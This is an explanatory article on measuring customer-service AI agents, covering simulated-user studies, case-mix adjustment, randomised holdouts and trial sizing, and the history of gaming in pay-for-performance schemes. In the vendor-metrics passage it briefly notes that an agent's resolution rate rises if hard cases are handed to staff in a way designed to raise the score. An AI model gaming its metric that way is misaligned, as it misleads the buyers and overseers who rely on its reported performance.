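Simulated users can only play out a conversation and estimate how a person would feel about it, so they can't show whether a real customer received a refund. Developers may still be tempted to use them in place of a survey because they always reply. Several studies from 2026 have compared such simulations with people.

The largest comparison of simulated users with people is *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026). In it, 451 people played customers of a shop or an airline in 165 tasks, and 31 simulators then did the same tasks with the same agent. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models, reaching up to 77.8%. These models were more cooperative than people and gave more information at once. For example, 29% of people's messages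 were short, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's.

Simulators also rated the service higher than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 18% of the scale for the agent's overall performance and by 55% for how human it seemed. More capable models weren't reliably better at imitating people. When the researchers instructed one simulator to behave more like the people they had observed, it improved on some features but became less realistic overall.

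An average can hide these errors. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 shopping tasks on which an agent's success rates with a simulated customer were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, averaging 50%. With people in the United States, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which seems close to the simulated average. But it succeeded with 30.8% of people on the tasks where it had always failed with the simulator, and with only 39.0% on those where it had succeeded 60% of the time. Chance probably explains part of these differences, because five simulated runs per task are too few to establish how hard a task is.

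The simulator also represented some groups worse than others. The agent succeeded with 50.6% of speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% of speakers of African American Vernacular English. The gap between simulated and real success rates, measured at each level of difficulty, averaged 11.7 points for Standard American English speakers and 20.3 points for African American Vernacular English speakers. A developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed much of the agent's trouble with speakers of African American Vernacular English.

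Using several simulators doesn't solve the problem, because models can agree with one another and still share the same error, as *Wrong Together* (2026) points out. It also cites research that found a "disengagement deficit" in several families of models. If simulated customers are less likely than real ones to lose interest and leave, they are especially poor substitutes for the people whom surveys already miss. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) cites a finding that simulated customers understate the differences between groups of real ones. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the share of valid simulated conversations generally fell as tasks included more details.

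The best evidence in favour of simulators comes from coding. In *SWE-Together* (2026), four people read pairs of coding sessions, one with a real user and one with a simulated user, and tried to identify the real one. They chose the simulated user 46% of the time, which is not clearly different from guessing. That simulator worked from records of real developers' sessions, which may be why it did so well. But a simulator can sound like a person and still misrepresent how often the agent succeeds. It is more useful to test whether simulated users reproduce the successes and failures of real conversations, which is one of the recent methods described in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026).

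Even the human results are a limited standard for the shop. Participants in both customer-service studies were playing a role, so none of them was waiting for money. The studies show how people talk to an agent, but not what happens to them a week later.

Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare many agents cheaply, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The shop could try 20 versions of its agent's instructions on simulated customers, test the best two with people, and then survey real customers about the version it launches.

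## Comparing agents on equal terms

Suppose the shop is considering replacing its support agent. Its audit found that the current agent, A, solves 54.5% of conversations. The vendor of agent B presents an equally careful audit from another shop, where B solves 45.5%. The 9-point difference may exist only because the other shop gives B harder conversations.

### How a better agent can have a lower rate

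Both shops sort requests into easy ones, such as tracking an order, and hard ones, such as a refund to an expired card:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy requests solved | 65% | 70% |
| Hard requests solved | 30% | 35% |
| Share of requests that are easy | 70% | 30% |
| All requests solved | 54.5% | 45.5% |

Agent B solves a larger share of both easy and hard requests, but its overall rate is lower because most of its requests are hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, and they call the blend of easy and hard cases the case mix.

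Rates can also differ because vendors count different things. An agent might receive 1,000 conversations, solve 450, leave 300 unsolved and hand 250 to human staff, who solve 200 of them. The vendor could truthfully report that the agent solved 45% of the conversations it received, that it solved 60% of those it kept, or that 65% of customers got a solution. The 60% would rise if the agent handed over more hard cases, whether those handovers were justified or designed to raise the score. The shop should divide by all conversations received, and report separately how many the agent solved alone and how many staff solved. It shouldn't compare the agent's rate with that of the staff, who get the cases the agent couldn't handle.

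Buyers of health apps have the same difficulty. *Digital health tools and point solutions* (Langer, Shaw and Glover, 2026) gives the example of a diabetes programme with 960 patients. Its "engagement rate" is 94% if the vendor counts everyone it tried to contact, 31% if it counts those it reached, and 5% if it counts those who used its tools.

### Putting agents on the same case mix

The shop can compare A and B by standardisation, which means calculating how each would do with the same case mix. It multiplies each agent's rate on each kind of request by that kind's share of the common mix, then adds up the results. If half the requests are easy, A solves 47.5% and B solves 52.5%. If 70% are easy, as at this shop, A solves 54.5% and B solves 59.5% (0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 35%).

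A buyer should use its own mix of easy and hard requests, because the mix can change which agent scores higher. An agent C that solved 60% of easy requests and 45% of hard ones would score higher than A at this shop, by 55.5% to 54.5%. At a shop where 90% of requests were easy, A would lead by 61.5% to 58.5%. The calculation assumes that the other shop's easy requests are as easy as this shop's, which someone should check by reading a sample.

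Two kinds of request are simple to compare separately, but ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 combinations, many with no customers. Researchers who compare hospitals usually fit a regression model instead. The model estimates how characteristics such as age and previous illness relate to the outcome, then predicts how each patient would have done with an average provider. The researchers compare each hospital's actual results with those predictions. If an average agent solved 67.5% of easy requests and 32.5% of hard ones, it would solve 57% of A's conversations and 43% of B's. A would be 2.5 points below its predicted rate and B 2.5 points above.

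In *Case-mix & patients' reports of outcome in Independent Sector Treatment Centres* (2008), Browne, Jamieson and colleagues used regression to compare 769 patients at six independent surgical centres in England with 1,895 patients at 20 NHS providers. The patients reported their own health three or six months after surgery. Most such studies combine a patient's answers into one score before adjusting it. In *Case‐Mix Adjustment of Multidimensional Patient‐Reported Outcomes to Assess Hospital Performance* (2026), Gutacker and Gu developed a method that adjusts each part of the questionnaire separately, because a patient characteristic may affect one part more than another. This would suit the shop's questionnaire, since a customer's age might be related to how long she spends on a problem but not to whether her refund arrives.

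Adjustment often changes hospital comparisons only a little. *Case-mix Adjustment of Patient Reported Experience Measures (PREMs)*, a review, describes one study in which 5% of health centres moved out of the best or worst category after adjustment, and another in which 14% of hospital trusts changed rank. In a third, adjustment removed about half of the gap between London and the rest of England on one question. Agents' caseloads probably differ more than hospitals' do, since each company decides which requests its agent receives. Sibert, Pfaff and colleagues (2021) found wide variation in how researchers adjust, in *Different Approaches for Case-Mix Adjustment of Patient-Reported Outcomes to Compare Healthcare Providers*, so the shop should agree on a method with both vendors before anyone sees the results.

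### What not to adjust for

*Value-based healthcare in ischemic stroke care* says adjustment is meant to remove the effect of factors outside the provider's control. Adjusting for something the agent caused can hide the agent's faults.

Adjusting for chat length can hide a real difference between agents, because long chats tend to go badly and an agent's behavior affects how many of its chats become long. Suppose two agents receive identical requests. One asks clear questions, and 20% of its chats become long. The other confuses people, and 60% of its chats become long. Both solve 80% of the requests in short chats and 40% of those in long ones. The clear agent solves 72% of requests overall and the confusing one 56%, but an analyst who adjusted for length would conclude that they were equally good.

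The same applies to the customer's mood at the end, the number of tools the agent used and whether staff had to take over. The shop should adjust only for things settled before the agent's first reply, such as the type of request and the customer's history. If a language model sorts requests into easy and hard, the shop should give it only the opening message. Even the opening message can mislead when a customer is writing for the second time, because she may be angry about the agent's earlier failure, so it is safer to classify her by her first message about the problem.

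### Why things improve after the worst month

A shop with only one agent may compare the months before and after the agent arrived. This is risky because people tend to seek help when things are at their worst, and things often improve from there anyway. Suppose the shop offers a new agent to the 500 customers who contacted it most in December, and their average falls from six contacts each that month to three in January. Many of them had an unusually bad December, perhaps because of a lost parcel, so the average would probably have fallen without the agent. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually partly due to chance or temporary trouble, so the next one tends to be closer to average.

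*Health Care Hotspotting* (2020) shows how large the error can be. The Camden Coalition, a group of health-care providers, ran a programme in which nurses, social workers and community health workers visited patients who were often in hospital. Researchers randomly assigned 800 such patients to the programme or to usual care. Comparing programme patients' admissions in the six months before and after enrolment suggested that the programme had cut admissions by 38 percentage points. But admissions had fallen similarly in the control group. Within 180 days, 62.3% of patients in the programme and 61.7% of the control group were back in hospital. The trial would have detected a 38-point reduction, though it could have missed one of up to about 6 points.

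Langer and colleagues warn that health-app vendors can benefit from the same effect. A vendor that enrols people who had a heart attack last year will see those patients' costs fall this year, because most of them won't need another major operation.

Regression to the mean also affects the choice between versions of an agent. If the shop tries 20 sets of instructions on 100 conversations each, and the agent's true solve rate is 54.5% with every set, the best of the 20 will still score about 64% on average. Its score will probably drop after launch. The shop should test the best set again on new conversations before it announces an improvement.

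### Holding some users back

The strongest comparison uses a holdout group of users randomly assigned to get no agent or to keep the old one. Apart from chance differences, random assignment balances the groups on everything that came before it, including things nobody recorded. Both groups also regress to the mean by about the same amount.

What the shop should randomise depends on whom the agent affects:

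| Unit | Suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| User | Agents that affect only the person they serve | People share accounts, or lose their assignment when they change device |
| Team of staff | Agents that change how staff work | A few unusual teams can distort the result |
| Period, such as alternate weeks | Agents that affect a queue everyone shares | Problems from one week carry over into the next |

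*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial that randomised 14.8 million visitors to 100 websites between May and September 2026. Visitors got no agent, a sales agent called Javo, or an agent built on a general-purpose model, and returning visitors kept their original assignment. Before the trial, the researchers ran the assignment and logging systems with no agent to check that the groups didn't differ, and 98 of the 100 sites passed. Revenue per visitor was 10.0% higher with Javo than with no agent (interval 5.1% to 14.9%), after deducting refunds and cancellations made up to 30 days after the trial.

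Tannenbaum works for Javo's vendor, so the study's design is more useful here than its result. The design avoids a common mistake by counting visitors who never opened the chat, but revenue measures the seller's benefit rather than the buyer's. The comparison between Javo and human sales staff is weaker because it covers only visitors who sent a message. In that comparison, 11.26% of visitors who messaged Javo bought something, as did 11.20% of those who messaged the staff. The two groups saw different chat windows, so different kinds of people may have started a conversation.

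The shop should likewise analyze all customers in the group they were assigned to, including those who ignored the agent. If 40% of customers use the agent and it raises their chance of a solution by 10 percentage points, the average gain across the group is 4 points. The shop can divide 4 by 0.40 to get the effect on users, provided that the offer of an agent had no effect on customers who ignored it and nobody in the holdout group used the agent.

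An evaluation shouldn't simply compare people who used the agent a lot with people who didn't. Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023), in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial*, reanalysed the Camden data and found fewer readmissions among patients who participated more in the programme. They argue that analysing all patients by their assigned group can miss real effects. That is possible, but nobody randomised participation, and patients who kept their appointments may have been more likely to stay out of hospital anyway. Several of the researchers also worked for the Camden Coalition.

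The agent may still affect users in the holdout group, which is called a spillover. If the agent takes half the shop's customers, the human queue gets shorter and holdout customers get faster service than they would without the agent. The comparison would then understate the agent's benefit. Alternating weeks with and without the agent for the whole shop would avoid this, though a refund that failed in an agent week might lead to a call the next week.

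Both groups should get the same questions at the same delay, such as a week after they asked for help. Data from the session alone would not include the returned $60. The shop should also compare the two response rates, since the agent could affect who answers.

### What happened at Alibaba

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of a support agent that Alibaba ran in August 2024 on Taobao, its Chinese marketplace. The company assigned 302 of 647 customer-service workers to supervise the agent, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. The agent was eligible only for standard requests, which made up 5.8% of the 680,676 chats. The supervising workers handled everything else as before.

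The agent finished 35% of its 11,069 chats without a human taking over, which is a kind of completion metric. The researchers also measured customers' ratings and whether customers came back about the same issue within seven days:

| Change with the agent | Standard requests | All other requests |
|---|---|---|
| Length of chat | About 15% shorter | About 2% shorter |
| Came back within seven days | 2.3 points more | 0.2 points more |
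| Rating out of 5 | 0.41 lower | 0.09 higher |

The drop in ratings for standard requests is clear, but the effect on repeat contacts is not. Wang and colleagues conclude that the agent didn't materially affect whether customers' problems got solved, but their main estimate is compatible with anything from slightly fewer repeat contacts to an increase of about 5 points. When they analysed the data by the hour instead of by the day, they found a statistically significant increase of 2.5 points. Repeat contacts are also an incomplete measure of failure because they don't count customers who give up.

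Chats that the agent finished alone received ratings 0.86 points lower than similar chats handled by workers without the agent, but customers were no more likely to return. Wang and colleagues think customers disliked how the agent communicated rather than what it achieved. The evidence for this is weaker than for the main results because whether a human takes over depends on how the chat goes. The researchers therefore had to match these chats with similar ones from the other workers' records, using only recorded characteristics.

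The improvement in other requests was a spillover. Workers with the agent switched away from chats about those requests less often, probably because they had less to do elsewhere. If Alibaba had randomised chats instead of workers, the same worker would have handled chats from both groups, and the comparison would not have shown this benefit.

The trial lasted 17 days, and Alibaba gave the agent to all its workers the day after the trial ended. The company had done the same after an earlier four-week trial of an AI assistant for 5,940 new workers, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Once everyone has the tool, there is no control group left for measuring whether the effects last.

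### How many answers a trial needs

If B really would solve 59.5% of this shop's requests and A solves 54.5%, the shop needs enough answers to distinguish a 5-point difference from chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and want an 80% chance of finding a real one, which they call 80% power. For two equal groups, the number of answers needed in each is about

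n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. With 0.545 and 0.595, this gives about 1,530 answers per group. If 20% of customers answer, the shop has to ask about 7,700 people in each group, or nearly seven weeks' worth of its customers. For refunds it could check the ledger instead, and would need only about 1,530 refunds per group. Halving the difference to 2.5 points would require about four times as many answers.

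Randomising teams also requires more answers, because customers served by the same team tend to have similar results. The shop has to multiply its sample by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of answers per team and ρ measures how similar results are within a team. With 200 answers per team and ρ of only 0.01, it would need about three times as many answers, or roughly 23 teams in each group.

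*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers a checklist of 33 guidelines for such trials. They are based on five principles:

- The outcome measures what the researchers say it measures.
- The AI, and not something else, caused the difference.
- The researchers state which people, tasks and systems the result applies to.
- The statistics are strong enough to support the claim.
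- Other people can check the work.

Under the guidelines, researchers should choose one primary outcome before the trial starts. If the shop tested 12 unrelated outcomes at the usual 5% threshold, it would have a 46% chance of finding at least one difference even if the agents were identical. A sensible primary outcome would be the share of customers who say a week later that their problem is completely solved.

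For new claims about AI's effects, the guidelines recommend a stricter threshold of 0.5%, which would raise the shop's requirement to about 2,600 answers per group. They allow a looser threshold for very large trials with a plan registered in advance. A shop choosing between two vendors can probably use the usual 5%, since a mistake would cost it money but wouldn't mislead a field of research.

The guidelines also suggest wording for reporting results. The shop might write: "Among customers who asked for help in March and April, assignment to agent B instead of agent A raised the share with a solved problem after one week by 5 percentage points (95% interval 1.5 to 8.5)." This wording doesn't imply the same gain at another shop or with next year's model. The guidelines draw on long experience in medicine and other fields, but nobody has yet tested whether following them improves AI trials.

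### When the model changes during the trial

A vendor might object that seven weeks is too long, because it will have updated the model before the trial ends. Researchers have this problem too. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run trials of how AI affects human performance. The interviewees said that AI systems changed quickly and that comparison groups' own use of AI kept shifting. METR had a related difficulty when programmers refused to work without AI.

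An update doesn't spoil the trial if the shop is buying a service that the vendor updates every month. The updates are part of the service, so the average effect over seven weeks is a reasonable guide. If the shop wants to know whether one version is better than another, the vendor has to freeze both, as Javo's vendor did a week before its trial. In either case, the shop should record the date of each change.

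A rolling holdout provides evidence for as long as the agent is in use. The shop could keep a random 10% of customers on the old service and choose a new 10% every few months, so that nobody misses out for long. With 10,000 customers a month and a 20% response rate, the margin of error would be about 7 points after one month and 3 points after six. The shop could then detect a large failure within a month or two and a smaller one later. A security fix should still go to everyone at once.

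With staggered releases, the shop can test each update by giving it to a random fifth of its customers and comparing them with the rest before extending it to everyone. The forum posts *Cyborg evals* and *we need to get serious about uplift studies* propose similar comparisons between people using the current model and people using the next one. However, errors build up over successive updates. If four updates each seem to add 2 points, with a margin of 5 points either way, the estimated total gain is 8 points with a margin of 10. These comparisons also can't show whether the original agent was better than having no agent.

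A company with many sites can start the agent at each site on a different, randomly chosen date. *Hotspotters Project*, the plan for a Dutch trial with patients who have problems in several areas of life, uses this design. Patients wait between two and eight months before the programme starts, so the researchers can see how much patients' use of care falls without it.

The shop could also recruit a panel of customers who agree to answer surveys regularly. If 60% of them replied, it would need about 2,600 people per group instead of 7,700. But panel members are volunteers, and only those who had recently needed help could report on the agent. Their standards may also change as they get used to the agent. The shop should assign them to the two versions at random and replace some of them periodically.

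Simulated customers would be even faster, but randomly assigning them may not keep the two groups comparable. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found that changing what a simulated user experiences can also change who that user seems to be, so the two groups end up containing different kinds of people. Specifying the user's relevant characteristics in advance reduced the problem substantially. The paper recommends treating such experiments as observational by default, so the shop would again have to account for differences in case mix.

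## Tying payment to results: what health care found

A fair comparison can show the shop that one agent solves more problems than another. The shop may then want to pay the vendor for results, as contracts priced per resolution already try to do. Governments have paid doctors, hospitals and job-training agencies this way for decades, long enough for researchers to study the effects.

### Why a bonus can make work worse

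Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, tried to explain why employers often pay fixed wages even when they have good, objective measures of output. Earlier theory had focused on risk, since workers want extra compensation when their pay depends partly on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most jobs include several tasks and that employers can measure some much better than others. A bonus for the measured task gives the worker a reason to put less effort into the others.

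Suppose a family doctor has 10 units of effort to divide between measured work (m), such as recording blood pressure, and unmeasured work (u), such as noticing a problem the patient hasn't mentioned. The value to patients is

4√m + 6√u

The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort on a task adds less than the one before. At the best split, a little more effort would add the same value on either task, so 2/√m = 3/√u and u is 2.25 times m.

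| How the doctor divides 10 units | m | u | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best split | 3.1 | 6.9 | 22.8 |
| Even split | 5 | 5 | 22.4 |
| Measured work only | 10 | 0 | 12.6 |

A salaried doctor who splits effort evenly loses less than 2% of the possible value, while one who responds only to a bonus for measured work (m) loses about 45%. The bonus might also make the doctor work harder, but matching the even split would take about 31 units of effort on measured work alone.

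Few doctors would ignore all the work that earns no bonus, and a modest bonus can help if they have been neglecting the measured work. For example, a doctor who starts with 1 unit on m and 9 on u produces 22.0, and moving 2 units to m raises this to 22.8. The two kinds of work may also support each other, as when a blood pressure reading leads to a conversation about smoking. In practice, the theory supports keeping bonuses weak where important work goes unmeasured, or giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people.

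### Points for Britain's family doctors

The Quality and Outcomes Framework, which the NHS began in 2004, gave family doctors a strong incentive to score well. It tied as much as 25% of their income to their scores, according to NEJM Journal Watch, which summarises medical research for doctors. In 2011–12, an average practice could earn up to 1,000 points, worth about £130 each.

Stephen Campbell and colleagues (2009) reviewed patients' records at 42 English practices, twice before the scheme and twice after it began. They scored the quality of care from 0 to 100:

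| | 1998 | 2003 | 2005 | 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 59 | 76 | 85 | 85 |
| Diabetes | 62 | 70 | 81 | 84 |
| Asthma | 60 | 70 | 84 | 85 |

Care was already improving before 2004, so comparing 2003 with 2005 would exaggerate the scheme's effect. The 2005 scores were about 12 points above the earlier trend for asthma, 8 for diabetes and 4 for heart disease. HCPLive counts the asthma and diabetes gains as real accelerations but notes that the faster improvement didn't last. That may be partly because practices had little room left to improve. By 2009–10, those in England were earning an average of 937 of the scheme's 1,000 points.

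NEJM Journal Watch reports that patients' views of access to care and of how doctors treated them did not change. Campbell and colleagues also found that patients became less likely to see their usual doctor once the scheme began.

Doctors could exclude patients from an indicator, for example if a patient refused treatment or was already on the highest safe dose. Without exclusions, the scheme might have paid doctors to press treatment on people who didn't want it, but doctors could also use exclusions to raise their scores easily. Tim Doran and colleagues (2006) found that the typical practice excluded about 6% of patients in the first year, while about 1% of practices excluded more than 15%. Hugh Gravelle and colleagues (2010) found signs of gaming in Scotland, where practices that fell short of a maximum payment in the first year tended to exclude more patients in the second.

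The effect on deaths is uncertain. Andrew Ryan and colleagues (2016) compared Britain with a weighted combination of other rich countries that had followed a similar path before 2004. They estimated that the scheme reduced deaths from the conditions it targeted by 3.7 per 100,000 people a year, with an interval from 8.2 fewer to 0.8 more. The result is often cited as showing no effect on mortality, but the interval also includes a reduction of 8.2 per 100,000, which would be about 5,000 fewer deaths a year in a country of 63 million.

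In 2014 the NHS stopped paying for some indicators, which let researchers see how much of the improvement depended on the money. Mark Minchin and colleagues (2018) followed 12 of these indicators, and six that still earned payment, at more than 2,800 practices. Scores on all 12 fell within a year, while the other six hardly changed. Among patients with high blood pressure, the share with a record of lifestyle advice fell by 62 percentage points. Thyroid testing fell by 12 points, and cholesterol control among heart patients by 11.

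The difference between those falls suggests that much of the loss was in record-keeping. A doctor has to type in that she gave advice, and may stop recording it when nobody pays for the entry, but laboratory results enter the record automatically. Testing also fell, though, so some of the care itself probably depended on the payment. An earlier study by Evangelos Kontopantelis and colleagues (2014) found that scores stayed fairly stable when the NHS withdrew other indicators, but many of those covered work that related indicators still rewarded.

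In *Successes and failures of pay for performance in the United Kingdom*, PNHP, a group of American doctors who campaign for national health insurance, quotes a review of the scheme's first decade. The reviewers concluded that care "probably" improved but that the effects were "not compelling". They also wrote that doctors resented constant on-screen reminders, which drew attention away from patients' own concerns, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would have predicted.

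### Bonuses and penalties for American hospitals

Medicare tried a smaller incentive with Premier, an alliance of hospitals, from 2003 to 2009. For the first three years, it ranked hospitals by quality on each of five conditions or operations. The top tenth received a 2% bonus on their Medicare payments for that condition or operation, and the next tenth received 1%. From late 2006, Medicare also rewarded hospitals for reaching a threshold based on the median score and for improving. Most of the quality measures covered the process of care, such as giving aspirin to heart attack patients.

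Peter Lindenauer and colleagues (2007) compared 207 of these hospitals with 406 that published their scores but received no bonus. Over two years, the hospitals in the scheme improved by 2.6 to 4.1 percentage points more than the others, after adjustment for differences between the groups. Rachel Werner and colleagues (2011) found that the other hospitals had caught up by the fifth year.

Patients in the Premier hospitals were no more likely to survive than patients elsewhere. Ashish Jha and colleagues (2012) tracked deaths within 30 days of admission for more than 6 million patients. The death rate started at 12.3% in the Premier hospitals and 12.4% elsewhere, and six years later it was 11.8% and 11.7%. With that many patients, a large benefit would have shown up. However, the bonuses were small, and in the first three years a low-ranked hospital had little chance of earning one.

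Medicare's readmission penalty, which began in October 2012, is based on an outcome. A hospital loses up to 3% of its basic Medicare payments (at most 1% in the first year) if too many patients return within 30 days. The penalty initially covered heart attacks, heart failure and pneumonia.

Rachael Zuckerman and colleagues (2016) found that readmissions for those conditions fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015. Readmissions for other conditions also fell, from 15.3% to 13.1%, so the targeted conditions improved by only about 1.5 percentage points more than the rest.

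Even some of that difference came from paperwork. In 2011, Medicare's claims system began to accept many more diagnoses for each patient. Patients therefore looked sicker on paper, which raised their predicted risk of readmission, and the adjusted readmission rate fell without any change in care. Christopher Ody and colleagues (2019) estimated that this accounted for about half of the programme's apparent effect. Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues (2018) attributed 63% of the adjusted reduction to patients being coded as more severely ill. The hospitals may only have been reporting illnesses that the old forms had no room for, rather than gaming the measure.

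Researchers also disagree about whether the penalty caused deaths. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues (2018) examined about 8 million hospital stays and found that deaths in the 30 days after discharge rose faster among patients with heart failure or pneumonia after the programme began. Most of the increase was among people who died without returning to hospital, which would be consistent with hospitals turning sick patients away. Rohan Khera and colleagues (2018), using similar records, found that these death rates were already rising before the penalties began and did not rise faster afterwards.

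The dispute is about how to project the earlier trend and whether hospitals admitted sicker patients in later years because they treated milder cases elsewhere. Medicare applied the penalty to nearly all ordinary hospitals at once, so there is no comparable group of exempt hospitals that could settle it.

Systematic reviews find a similar pattern across schemes. Aaron Mendelson and colleagues (2017) reviewed 69 studies and concluded that paying for performance may improve the process of care outside hospital, but had not been shown to improve health consistently in any setting. A Cochrane review by Anthony Scott and colleagues (2011) found only seven studies of payments to primary care doctors good enough to include, and judged them insufficient to support or reject such payments. Deaths are rare enough that most trials of a small bonus would miss a real effect on them, but a payer who promises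 better health should have stronger evidence than these reviews found.

### Job training and the choice of date

Job-training agencies in the United States worked under similar contracts from the 1980s. Under the Job Training Partnership Act, agencies earned bonuses if enough of their trainees had jobs, at good enough wages, on the day their enrolment ended. The agencies chose that day and could wait up to 90 days after training ended.

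Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found that agencies used this freedom to improve their scores. They reported trainees with jobs promptly and kept those without jobs enrolled in case they found one. Agencies also took advantage of the end of the financial year. Suppose the standard is 60%, and an agency has reported 100 trainees, 70 of them with jobs, but has yet to report another 15 who are unemployed. Reporting all 15 in June would lower its rate to 70 out of 115, or 61%, which still earns the bonus, and the agency would begin July with no unemployed trainees left to report.

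None of this helped a trainee find work. Courty and Marschke also found signs that the manipulation made the training less effective, so the harm went beyond the bonus money.

The measure was also a poor guide to how much the training had raised people's later earnings. James Heckman, Carolyn Heinrich and Jeffrey Smith (2002) found this by comparing agencies' short-term employment scores with the results of a randomised trial of the same programme. An agency could therefore score well, without any manipulation, by enrolling people who would have found jobs anyway.

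### Six kinds of gaming, and what limits them

Gaming means raising a score without improving what the score is meant to measure. It takes several forms, and a rule that prevents one may not prevent the others.

Providers paid by results can choose easier cases. Yujing Shen (2003) studied drug and alcohol treatment in Maine after the state began to base funding on results. The share of patients with the most severe problems fell by 7% among those whose treatment the state funded this way. It did not fall among patients covered by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, whose treatment was outside the scheme. Setting each patient's target relative to their own starting point reduces the temptation to choose easier cases, and so does having someone other than the provider decide who is eligible.

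Hospitals can also record the patients they have under categories that pay more. Medicare, for example, pays more for some kinds of pneumonia than for others. Elaine Silverman and Jonathan Skinner (2004) found that between 1989 and 1996, the share of pneumonia patients recorded under the most expensive category rose by 10 percentage points in non-profit hospitals, 23 in for-profit hospitals, and 37 in hospitals that converted from non-profit to for-profit. Independent coders can catch this by rereading a random sample of patients' notes.

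The job-training agencies gamed their results by choosing the reporting date. The remedy is to measure everyone at a fixed interval, using data from a source the provider doesn't control. The programme that replaced the Job Training Partnership Act did this by taking trainees' earnings from state wage records for set periods after they left.

A cut-off can concentrate effort on cases close to it. When the English NHS told emergency departments to deal with patients within four hours, many patients left in the last minutes before the deadline. Jonathan Gruber and colleagues (2018) found that hospitals met the target partly by admitting more people to wards. They also estimated that affected patients waited 19 minutes less and that deaths among them fell by 14%. Behaviour that looks like gaming can therefore accompany a real benefit. Increasing payment gradually with performance makes a single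 cut-off matter less.

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, paying for some tasks can lead people to neglect others, and British family doctors provide a documented example. Doran and colleagues (2011) tracked paid and unpaid activities at 148 practices. By the third year, unpaid activities had fallen slightly below the level expected from earlier trends. Matt Sutton and colleagues (2010) found a benefit in Scotland, where doctors also began to record more information they weren't paid to record about patients with the targeted diseases. A payer can watch for neglect by tracking some measures not tied to payment and changing them from time to time.

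Finally, providers can falsify the record. In 2014 the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs investigated its hospital in Phoenix, where waiting times counted towards staff awards and pay rises. For a sample of new patients, the hospital had reported an average wait of 24 days, when the true average was 115. Another 1,700 veterans were waiting but did not appear on the official list. A national audit then found that 13% of scheduling staff had been told to enter a false date. Random checks against records that staff can't edit are the main defence, together with penalties large enough to deter falsification.

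Defenders of performance pay can reply that most of these effects were modest. In the second year of the British scheme, Doran and colleagues (2008) found that practices excluded a median of 5.3% of patients, and that exclusions accounted for only about 1.5% of the scheme's cost. Zuckerman and colleagues checked whether hospitals had disguised readmissions by keeping patients "under observation" without admitting them, and found no link between the change in a hospital's readmissions and the change in its observation stays. Heckman, Smith and Christopher Taber (1996) found that caseworkers at one Texas job-training centre favoured the applicants least likely to find work, even though this lowered the caseworkers' scores.

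These are good reasons not to assume that everyone cheats. But they mostly concern professionals with a strong sense of duty to the people they serve, and researchers can count only the gaming that leaves evidence. A payer dealing with a different kind of provider has less reason to expect the same restraint.

### Paying hospitals for what patients say

Few of these schemes tied payment to patients' own reports. The main exception was Medicare's hospital programme, which bases part of each hospital's payment on a survey of patients' experience. Until 2017, that part of the payment also depended on patients' answers about how often staff had controlled their pain well and how often staff had done everything they could to help.

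Doctors complained that this put pressure on them to prescribe opioids during an epidemic of addiction. In the policy's last year, at most 0.05% of a hospital's basic payments depended on pain scores, because Medicare withheld 2% of those payments, the survey made up a quarter of the hospital's score, and pain accounted for up to 10 of the survey's 100 points. But managers also passed the scores on to individual doctors, for whom they could matter more.

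Jay Lee and colleagues (2017) compared opioid prescribing with pain scores among more than 31,000 surgical patients at 47 hospitals in Michigan. Hospitals that prescribed more opioids after surgery didn't get better pain scores. This suggests that prescribing more was a poor way to raise the score, but doctors could still have felt pressure to try it.

CMS said it knew of no study proving harm, but removed the pain questions from the payment formula as a precaution. In 2018 it replaced them on the survey with questions about whether staff had talked to patients about their pain. It dropped those in 2019, after Congress had acted against such questions. Hospitals lost a measure of something only patients can report, because of a side effect nobody had clearly demonstrated. CMS might have avoided this if it had tracked opioid prescribing alongside the pain scores from the start.

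### ACCESS, which pays for reported improvement

Medicare went much further in July 2026 with its ACCESS model, which pays organisations to manage long-term conditions using technology such as apps, remote monitoring and AI. CMS's *Advancing Chronic Care with Effective, Scalable Solutions (ACCESS) Model Request for Applications* sets out a voluntary ten-year test. For some conditions, full payment depends mostly on patients' answers to questionnaires. CMS compares this approach with the pricing of AI services, where serving one more customer costs so little that a seller can afford to put its fee at risk.

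The model began with four groups of conditions, which CMS calls tracks. Two cover heart, kidney and metabolic conditions and rely on measurements such as blood pressure. The third covers chronic muscle and joint pain, the fourth covers depression and anxiety, and both rely on PROMs.

CMS's *Model Payment Amounts and Performance Targets* gives the rules up to the end of 2027. An organisation can receive up to $180 for a patient's first year in either of the PROM tracks, compared with $360 or $420 in the others. Medicare pays $144 (80%) of the $180, and the patient owes the rest unless the organisation waives it. Medicare pays $12 a month until it has paid $72, then withholds the other $72 until the year ends.

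How much of the withheld money the organisation gets depends on the share of its patients who met every target. At 50% or more, it gets everything. Below that, it earns

(share of patients who met their targets ÷ 50%) × full payment

but never less than half, so it keeps at least the money already paid. With 1,000 patients and a success rate of 40%, an organisation would earn 80% of $144,000, or $115,200. CMS can also terminate organisations that do badly.

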